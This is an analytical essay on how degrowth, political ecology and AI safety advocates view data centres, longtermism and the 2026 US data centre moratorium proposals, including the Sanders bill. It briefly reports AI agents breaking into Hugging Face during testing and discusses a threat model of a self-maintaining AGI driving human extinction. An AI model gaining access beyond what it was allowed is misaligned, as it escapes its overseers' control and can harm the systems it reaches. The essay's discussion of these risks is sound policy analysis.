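The two camps divide over longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Counting those future people makes reducing the risk of extinction far more valuable. A project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives if one counts only the 8 billion people alive today, and about 10 million if one also counts 10 trillion people who might live later.

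Pollution that killed 1,300 people a year would seem acceptable for a project worth 10 million lives, even if the estimate of one in a million was little more than a guess. The larger figure can be used this way to justify almost anything. Hogan and Lepage-Richer see longtermist speculation behind the industry's extraction of resources, since any mine can seem worthwhile if the future it is meant to bring about is good enough.

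The case for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people alive today. Masley expects machines to be able to do most of what a human mind can do within his lifetime, so he has ordinary reasons to worry about them.

Degrowth advocates have also cared about future generations since Georgescu-Roegen warned that production uses up what later generations will need. They differ from longtermists mainly in how they treat gains and losses. Longtermists usually add them up across everyone who might ever live, whereas the Doughnut sets minimums that a gain elsewhere cannot offset. A degrowth advocate can therefore care as much about a child born in 2300 as about one born today, and still refuse to let a village lose its water to raise the future child's chance of existing by one in a million.

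### Whether growth is welcome once AI is safe

Many safety advocates believe that controlling AI would make an enormous expansion of human life possible. *Varieties of Doom* describes LessWrong, a website where people developed many of the ideas about AI risk, as driven by the quest to defeat death. It quotes a story in which humanity's descendants have spread from star to star.

O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide democratically how much is enough. If researchers solved the alignment problem, many safety advocates would want to speed up AI development, but degrowth advocates would still want limits.

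How soon this disagreement matters depends on how fast energy use grows. Pueyo points out that even nuclear fusion and solar power beamed from space would eventually warm the planet, because all the energy ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If they used 60 times as much, the extra heat would equal about 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, nearly as strong a warming influence as human activity has now. Energy use would take about 200 years to rise that far at 2 per cent growth a year, but less than 16 years at 30 per cent, the rate in the most explosive AI forecasts.

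Waste heat is therefore a serious argument against explosive growth on Earth but a weak one against ordinary growth. It doesn't apply to growth that uses no additional energy. Pueyo accepts that GDP could keep rising without more energy or materials, for example through online services, and doubts only that this would make people better off.

### Four test cases

Imaginary projects make it possible to separate objections that real data centres combine. The table gives the answers that each camp's premises imply.

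| Project | Degrowth | Political ecology | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence on wholly clean power | Oppose | Oppose under corporate ownership | Oppose |
| Small, efficient model with dangerous abilities | No objection on resource grounds | Depends on who controls it | Restrict or prohibit |
| Vast computing programme for safety or climate research | Accept within a total cap | Depends on who directs it | Depends on what it trains |
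| Treaty that freezes frontier training while everyday use grows | Not enough | Not enough | Support |

If a superintelligence project ran on a five-gigawatt desert campus with its own solar panels and batteries, and with cooling that used almost no water, safety advocates would object exactly as much as if it burned coal. Degrowth advocates would object to the metals and land it required, and also to the loss of power for other uses, a point Bender and colleagues made in 2021. The campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, which could instead replace enough gas power to avoid about 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The objection about other uses is weaker if nobody would have built the panels for any other purpose.

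The two camps agree about this project only while a company is running it. If an international public body owned the campus, in a world that had given up the pursuit of growth, a political ecologist would have much less to object to. O'Neill and colleagues think AGI would be much less risky in such a world, though they would still prefer tool AI. Safety advocates would still want to stop the project until someone could show how to control the resulting system.

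Suppose someone trains a model that can help design a biological weapon, using 16 chips for two weeks. At about a kilowatt per chip, the training takes roughly as much electricity as an American home uses in six months. A critic who cares only about resources has no reason to object. The model even has some qualities that degrowth writers look for in technology, since it is cheap, runs on local equipment and doesn't depend on a distant corporation.

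Vetter's matrix includes effects on living things, so an assessor could reject the model because of how people might use it. But many political ecologists favour open-source development as a way to break up corporate power, and here it would give everyone access to a model that can design weapons. An electricity cap wouldn't stop this model either, and might encourage more like it by rewarding energy efficiency. Of the four cases, this is the hardest to address with one policy that serves both camps.

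A vast research programme running on a one-gigawatt campus would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 2 per cent of what all data centres used in 2025. If the campus ran on gas, it would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A climate research programme would offset that if it achieved 0.25 per cent of the emissions savings that the IEA thinks AI tools could bring in 2035. But if governments ignored the results, as O'Neill and colleagues would fear, the programme would only add to emissions.

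Degrowth advocates could support the campus under a cap, because it would have to replace other computing, such as advertising. If they agree with O'Neill and colleagues that AI may pose a greater existential risk than climate change, they would have good reason to make room for safety research. Safety advocates would want to know what the campus trained. Studying existing models is fairly safe, but studying more dangerous ones may mean building them. A company can also call work "safety" when it mainly improves its products.

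A treaty freezing frontier training would give safety advocates most of what they want, but growth in everyday AI use would cancel the electricity savings within a few years. Bender and colleagues warned that running models might use far more energy than training them. Degrowth advocates would therefore need to add a cap on total use. Political ecologists would point out that the companies with the best models when the freeze began might keep their lead for as long as it lasted.

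Some safety advocates would also have doubts. Masley worries, among other risks, that AI systems could gradually come to run society in ways people can't follow, much as nobody fully understands the market. Today's models might partly cause this if enough offices, courts and banks used them. The companies Pueyo describes, which grow without serving anyone, are an economic version of the same fear, so it may be a better starting point for talks between the camps than electricity.

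### Linking the two research communities

O'Neill and colleagues want AI researchers to study post-growth economics and post-growth researchers to take AI seriously. To persuade the post-growth researchers, they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the computer scientists who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved from 2062 to 2032 between 2020 and April 2026.

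The paper combines two sets of complaints that are partly independent. The race to build AGI would be just as dangerous if data centres used no resources, and a well-controlled AGI could still drain rivers. But if competition eased, companies would have less reason both to skip safety tests and to build data centres ahead of demand. Pueyo makes this connection explicit, suggesting that degrowth could slow technological change to a more manageable pace by relaxing the pressure to innovate.

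The paper describes another link, in which AI-generated misinformation weakens public institutions, leaving them less able to supervise AI. These institutions also have to enforce limits on pollution. Both links are good reasons for the communities to work together, but they don't show that every post-growth policy makes AI safer. A shorter working week, for example, would do little to keep a superintelligence under control.

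### Remmelt Ellen and the needs of machines

Ellen, who posts as Remmelt on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the ecological and safety complaints much more closely. He regards AI's infrastructure as toxic to living things and expects it to kill everyone if machines ever learn to maintain it without people. He has left effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety work, over what he calls its "overreaches".

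*The convergent dynamic we missed* sets out the argument in steps:

1. Machine parts wear out, so an AGI that looked after itself would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make new ones.
2. The parts would vary and change over time. Those whose side effects happened to help in making more of them would become more common, as in natural selection.
3. Machines and living things need different conditions. People need air, water and mild temperatures, while making hardware requires extreme heat and toxic chemicals.
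4. The AGI could not detect and correct every side effect, and the harmful changes that escaped its checks would be the ones that spread.
5. The planet would therefore drift towards conditions that suit machines and kill people.

Safety researchers usually worry that an AI will seek resources to reach its goals. Ellen argues that the AI's goals hardly matter, because selection acts on the system's parts whatever the whole system's goals are. Pueyo makes a similar argument about companies. Ellen cites an estimate by a collaborator, Forrest Landry, that the selection process would wipe out ecosystems in less than 500 years.

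This argument combines ecological and safety concerns coherently, because in it environmental damage causes extinction. Neither cleaner electricity nor kinder goals for the AGI would help. But its conclusion is that extinction is certain, even though several of its steps are only possibilities.

Natural selection needs copies that differ and pass on their differences. Ellen emphasises that hardware is standardised, which makes such differences rarer, and computers can check copied code against the original almost perfectly. The fourth step assumes that the remaining errors would always build up faster than they could be corrected. Different needs also don't have to conflict. A chip factory keeps its heat and chemicals inside the building, and the finished chips work well at temperatures that people find comfortable. One reader, commenting on *The convergent dynamic we missed*, suggests that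 an aligned AI could keep most of its machinery on other planets. Ellen could answer that the system keeping the machinery there would drift too, but that again assumes that nothing could correct the drift.

The post explains why machines might evolve faster than animals, partly because factories can make new hardware in days or months, but it doesn't derive the 500-year figure. The argument also applies only to machines that make their own replacements. People still design today's chips, run the mines and decide where to put the turbines, so pollution in Memphis is evidence about a company and its regulators, not about how self-sustaining machines would evolve.

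## What happened when the two camps backed the same measures

Few people have tried, as Ellen does, to combine the ecological and safety complaints in a single theory. In politics, both camps backed a halt to building data centres. Environmental groups called for it first, and a few politicians later cited the fear of superintelligence as another reason.

### From planetary boundaries to a moratorium

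In February 2025, days before an AI summit in Paris, about a hundred civil society groups urged the world leaders attending to keep AI within planetary boundaries. Their joint statement contained 15 demands, according to Green Web Foundation's *Within Bounds*. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* lists the five headings the demands fell under, which included phasing out fossil fuels and making supply chains responsible. Another heading, "Bring computing within limits", comes close to the cap that degrowth economists want.

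The American campaign that followed made a simpler demand, a complete halt to approving and building data centres. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for this in October 2025, and on 8 December more than 230 organisations repeated the demand to Congress, according to the group's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). They included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and many local groups that had fought pipelines, fracking or nuclear waste, but no AI safety organisations.

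Food & Water Watch's letter *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) gives electricity, water, carbon emissions, household bills and lost jobs as reasons for a halt. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. It also cites an AI executive's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, so the signatories don't treat the technology as useless.

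Some of the campaign's figures are doubtful. Food & Water Watch calculated that by 2028, AI data centres could use 720 billion gallons (2.7 trillion litres) of water a year "simply to cool the facilities". That is about 40 times Berkeley Lab's estimate of the water all American data centres evaporated for cooling in 2023. It is also about three times the lab's combined total for cooling and power stations, so the group may have counted power-station water as cooling water. The letter blames data centres for most of a 21.3 per cent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024, although prices in those years tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster.

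In June 2026 more than 520 groups signed a similar letter, in which they asked only for a halt to "hyperscale" (very large) data centres. A new national coalition began supporting local campaigns the same day, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

### Towns, then states

Local governments acted well before Congress did. More than 100 communities had adopted moratoria by late March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

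Maine nearly became the first state to do the same. Its legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support, Brookings reports.

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt to data centre permits, along with measures to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a less restrictive executive order, under which state officials stopped reviewing incomplete applications for data centres that can draw at least 50 megawatts while another department studies their effects (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*). Hochul said that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, less water or more noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers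 over statewide data center moratorium*), and none of those reasons concerns what the computers do.

The order's 50-megawatt threshold exempts many projects. The Rockland County Business Journal reports that the order didn't apply to a 15-megawatt expansion the company DataBank planned in Orangetown, because the whole site would stay below 50 megawatts. After months of protest, the town's planning board required a deeper environmental review anyway. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that in December the legislature's stricter bill was on its way to Hochul, and its supporters rallied for her signature.

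Elsewhere, states became less eager to attract the industry. Bernard (2026), who tracks bills for an environmental justice network, reports in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 11 per cent of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures offered new or larger incentives for data centres, compared with about 32 per cent of the 308 bills in an earlier count.

National politicians from both parties also took up the demand for a data center moratorium. After heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act while it still controlled the Senate, and a moratorium was among his plans, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of leading and incoming House Democrats called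 for one on 17 November. Congress had not passed one by early December. In Washington State that week, the governor supported tighter regulation while environmental justice advocates pressed for a halt, according to Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026).

### The moratorium bill, clause by clause

Only one prominent measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is meant to serve both camps. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026 as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The table summarises the text of the Senate bill.

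| Clause | Main content | Complaints it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Warnings about AI from executives and scientists | Safety, jobs |
| Definition | Sites that develop or run AI "at scale", and some others above 20 megawatts | Safety, resources |
| Halt | No construction or upgrading until Congress passes new laws | All |
| Conditions for lifting the halt | Federal approval of AI products, shared gains, rules for later data centres | All |
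| Public reports | Water, energy, emissions, noise and wages at each site | Resources, working conditions |
| Export ban | No hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws | Mainly safety |

The bill's 16 findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out", six predictions that machines will replace workers, and six calls to regulate or pause AI, among them the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and 2025 statement. Only one finding concerns electricity, and none mentions water or carbon. The clauses that follow barely deal with training models, though someone who read only the findings would expect them to.

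The definition covers two kinds of site. A company that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define, is covered however small its data centre is. Any other site above 20 megawatts is covered if it cools its hardware with liquid or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Nat Purser objects in Asterisk that this would include ordinary cloud and business computing. Someone worried about electricity might welcome that, but would object that the definition leaves out some large sites. A 200-megawatt data centre that streamed video from air-cooled racks of 10 kilowatts each would not be covered, even if its cooling towers evaporated a great deal of water.

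The halt is stricter than most local ones. It would stop projects already under way and forbid "upgrading" existing data centres. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so officials might decide that replacing old chips is an upgrade. That would close one of the main ways around a building ban.

Congress could end the halt only by passing laws that met every condition and expressly lifted the halt. The government would have to approve AI products before their release, checking among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". Other laws would have to prevent job losses from AI and share its wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise household bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would need local approval and have to create union jobs.

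For safety advocates, the bill's weakness is that it requires approval only before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while still in testing, so such approval might have come too late. The bill also doesn't limit what companies may train in their existing data centres.

Degrowth economists would notice that the bill sets no cap to follow the pause. Once the laws were in place, a company that paid union wages, built its own wind farms and gained local support could keep expanding. A strict court might find that every new data centre worsens climate change, since making the chips and steel causes emissions, but the bill doesn't require a planned reduction in computing.

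The moratorium ends only when all its conditions are met, so neither camp could end it by solving its own problem. Even if researchers learned to control superintelligence, construction would still have to wait for rules on union labour. A later Congress could, however, repeal the moratorium.

The reporting clause would help ecological critics most. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly figures for each site, including air measurements at its boundary, and could check them through inspections and subpoenas. People living beside xAI's turbines in Memphis had no such record. But companies wouldn't have to disclose what they trained or how they divided their compute, which Lifland and other safety researchers want to know.

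The export ban is a response to the objection that companies would take their chips abroad. It covers hardware for any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill requires at home. The United States itself wouldn't meet that standard on the day the ban began. A government with strict rules on dangerous AI but no plan to prevent job losses might not qualify either. The ban would protect communities abroad from displaced American projects, but it would also deny chips to a public computing centre in a poor country, even though many post-growth researchers want to share AI internationally.

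### Few opponents want a smaller economy

Hardly any prominent opponents of data centres call for degrowth. The halt proposed in the 2025 letter would last only until the government adopts adequate regulations. Of the groups that explained their support for the 2026 letter, one wants economic support for small businesses and another wants lawmakers to put Main Street before Wall Street. Representative André Carson, who cosponsored the moratorium bill, said data centres could create good union jobs (Office of Rep. André Carson, *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill*, 2026).

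Hawley's main concern is household bills. He and a Democratic colleague had already proposed making data centres provide their own power so that other customers wouldn't pay for it. A company could obey that rule by running gas turbines, which would pollute the air nearby.

Surveys suggest that most people who object to data centres aren't thinking about superintelligence. Masley cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which opponents could explain their objections at length, in their own words, and very few gave a reason from the AI safety worldview. Brookings reports that the most common worries in recent polls are environmental effects, costs and large technology companies building nearby.

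People answer an open-ended survey question with what comes to mind first, which may not be everything they believe. When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans directly about superintelligence in a 2025 poll, most wanted it delayed. Many of the same people might mention only their electricity bill when asked about a nearby data center.

Polls on moratoria are even harder to interpret. In June 2026 the Siena Research Institute asked people to rate the idea of New York issuing no new permits for large data centres for a year as good, bad or in between. The wording included neither AI nor any reason for a halt, so neither camp can count the people who approved as supporters of its argument.

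Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes local fights over data centres as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. That could be true of many people, but most of them would still not fear human extinction. The letters to Congress also object to cryptocurrency data centres, which campaigners would have little reason to include if AI were their only concern.

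### What each side might gain from an alliance

The simplest argument for joining forces is that neither camp is large, while opposition to data centres is widespread and crosses party lines. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, sees a chance to unite rural and urban voters. The organiser Astra Taylor told The New Republic that many rural residents and Republicans resent data centres being built without their knowledge or consent.

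Safety advocates could also reach people who have never considered their argument. One reader who replied to Purser in Asterisk thinks people worried about the environment or their jobs may listen to warnings about AI if the same bill addresses their concerns. The reader compares this with the campaign to build more housing, which unites property developers, free-market economists and socialists who otherwise dislike one another. The comparison is encouraging, but those allies all want more homes. If data centres became clean and quiet, many of their opponents would have no reason to stay in an alliance against superintelligence.

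Another reader argues that the bill, with its export ban, is the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office has proposed. Purser agrees that it would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass. Even Masley thinks a national measure of this kind might be good policy.

### Whose issue AI safety becomes

Purser worries that a bill led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties. Some safety advocates go further and expect opponents to dismiss every later proposal to govern compute as environmental populism. These advocates would prefer that the bill fail after making the idea of a pause respectable in Washington.

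Purser also accepts that the bill might prompt Republicans to think harder about AI, and several have since supported moratoria. Nancy Mace backed one in South Carolina before Hawley called for a national one. But when Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, all nine of her cosponsors were Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). So the idea of a moratorium is no longer seen as entirely left-wing, but the one bill that quotes extinction warnings still is. This may be because of its conditions on union labour and sharing wealth. If so, safety advocates could seek Republican support for a narrower bill.

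Purser also criticizes the bill's priorities, calling it a "progressive policy grab bag" that makes Congress less likely to solve any of the problems in it. She would rather fund a strong safety institute with mandatory tests for frontier models, protect whistleblowers, and control chip exports separately from the bill's other conditions.

Purser's readers accused her of judging the bill by an old statement. In a February column in CounterPunch, *We Need a Federal Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026), Sanders began with land, water and electricity costs, but by March he was putting the safety of humanity first. Purser replied that the legally binding clauses still give labour and resources as much weight as safety. She is right about those clauses, though Sanders had changed his emphasis, as her readers said. He has discussed AI with Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Purser doesn't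 doubt that his concern is sincere.

### Borrowed arguments

Masley objects to an alliance mainly on grounds of honesty. Safety advocates ask the public to accept an extraordinary claim, that machines may soon outthink people and escape their control. He thinks that if advocates also repeat water figures they know are wrong, people will have good reason to distrust the larger claim. Bad figures would also draw supporters who don't check evidence into a field that depends on careful judgement. He knows of no AI safety group that knowingly repeats false figures.

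He adds that exaggerated environmental claims make it harder to take AI seriously, because someone who believes that each chatbot reply wastes a bottle of water will struggle to believe that the system is powerful. The 2025 letter treats AI as both wasteful and able to replace millions of workers, which suggests that people can hold both beliefs, at least where jobs are concerned.

An alliance wouldn't require anyone to repeat false claims. A safety advocate could speak beside a resident of Boxtown about turbines, or cite the rising cost of power in the PJM region, without exaggerating. Masley himself goes beyond the evidence when he says communities would usually choose to allow data centres if they knew all the costs and benefits. Some towns have little water to spare on the hottest days, and officials who rejected projects for that reason may have fully understood the trade-off.

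### A symbolic victory

Masley also fears that moratoria will replace rules for AI models. If one candidate wants strict regulation of the most dangerous models and another wants to ban data centres, he argues, voters may well think the second is tougher on AI companies. A politician who has passed a moratorium, or only called for one, can claim to have dealt with AI, and whoever next proposes rules for frontier models will seem to be asking for a second AI law.

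This is a reasonable worry about a measure like New York's, which can run its full year without any decision about AI models. It applies less to the Sanders bill, under which construction could not resume until Congress passed a law requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Masley accepts that voters might get both kinds of law, and he offers no case in which a moratorium has displaced a law on AI models. Researchers could test his theory by checking whether states that paused construction passed fewer rules for AI models than similar states that did not.

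He takes AI companies' low spending on fighting the backlash as a sign that it doesn't frighten them. Yet according to Long and Webb (2026), in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, supporters of the industry feared that New York's order would embolden Democrats elsewhere. Companies may be much more worried about losing many sites than about losing one.

Some critics of corporate power agree with Masley that data centres are a distraction, but for nearly the opposite reason. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) suspect that companies are content to argue about data centres while they take over whole industries. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a Michigan township of 3,000 people whose officials rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and won a settlement that let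 them build. Schneier and Sanders think protests succeed mostly against early, speculative plans that might have failed anyway.

Schneier and Sanders would tax AI computation and develop publicly controlled AI, and they want organisers to reject talk of superintelligence. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of a New York primary in which AI safety was an issue, and Schneier and Sanders call the companies' positions more marketing than principle. That may be a fair description of the companies, but the danger could still be real. The distrust is mutual, since some potential allies of the safety camp regard its central warning as an advertisement.

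### The left's own objection

Holly Buck, who studies environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, calls moratoria a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. Supporters want to stop wealth from becoming more concentrated, but she expects moratoria to concentrate it further. This could happen if a ban on building data centres left the companies that already own them with fewer new competitors, allowing them to charge more for computing. Buck also thinks moratoria borrow the methods of residents who oppose any construction near their homes, and she raises questions of global justice. Her *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* proposes regulating AI as a utility and creating public jobs for people it displaces.

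Aaron Regunberg answers her in Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026). He sees the farmers, suburban homeowners and teenagers at zoning meetings as the working-class coalition the left has long hoped for. He argues that a moratorium is only a means to an end, because it gives the public something that companies need and will bargain for.

The bargain depends on how much companies need the site. A town has little leverage over a developer with ten other offers or enough money to sue. A large state has more, and Congress has by far the most because companies would have to leave the country to avoid its rules. So Regunberg's argument works best for the national bill, which is also the hardest moratorium to pass. Buck's concern about existing owners would remain as long as the halt lasted, unless the government also regulated what they charged and whom they served.

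### Using the time

Brookings argues that a pause achieves little by itself. It says officials should use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more and negotiate agreements that benefit residents. It also says states should protect electricity customers whether or not they pause construction, and warns that longer bans could threaten the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly.

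New York's order follows much of this advice, since the state is studying the effects of data centres during the pause. Supporters of moratoria can also argue that companies have more reason to disclose and negotiate while they can't build. The AI Now Institute gives a further reason for acting nationally. When a data centre connects to the grid in one town, bills can rise for every customer in the region, including those in places that had no say in the agreement.

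The same advice is harder to follow for the risks that safety advocates care about. New York can measure noise or count gallons within a year, but nobody knows whether a year would be long enough to learn how to control a much more capable AI, and the state's order doesn't call for that research.
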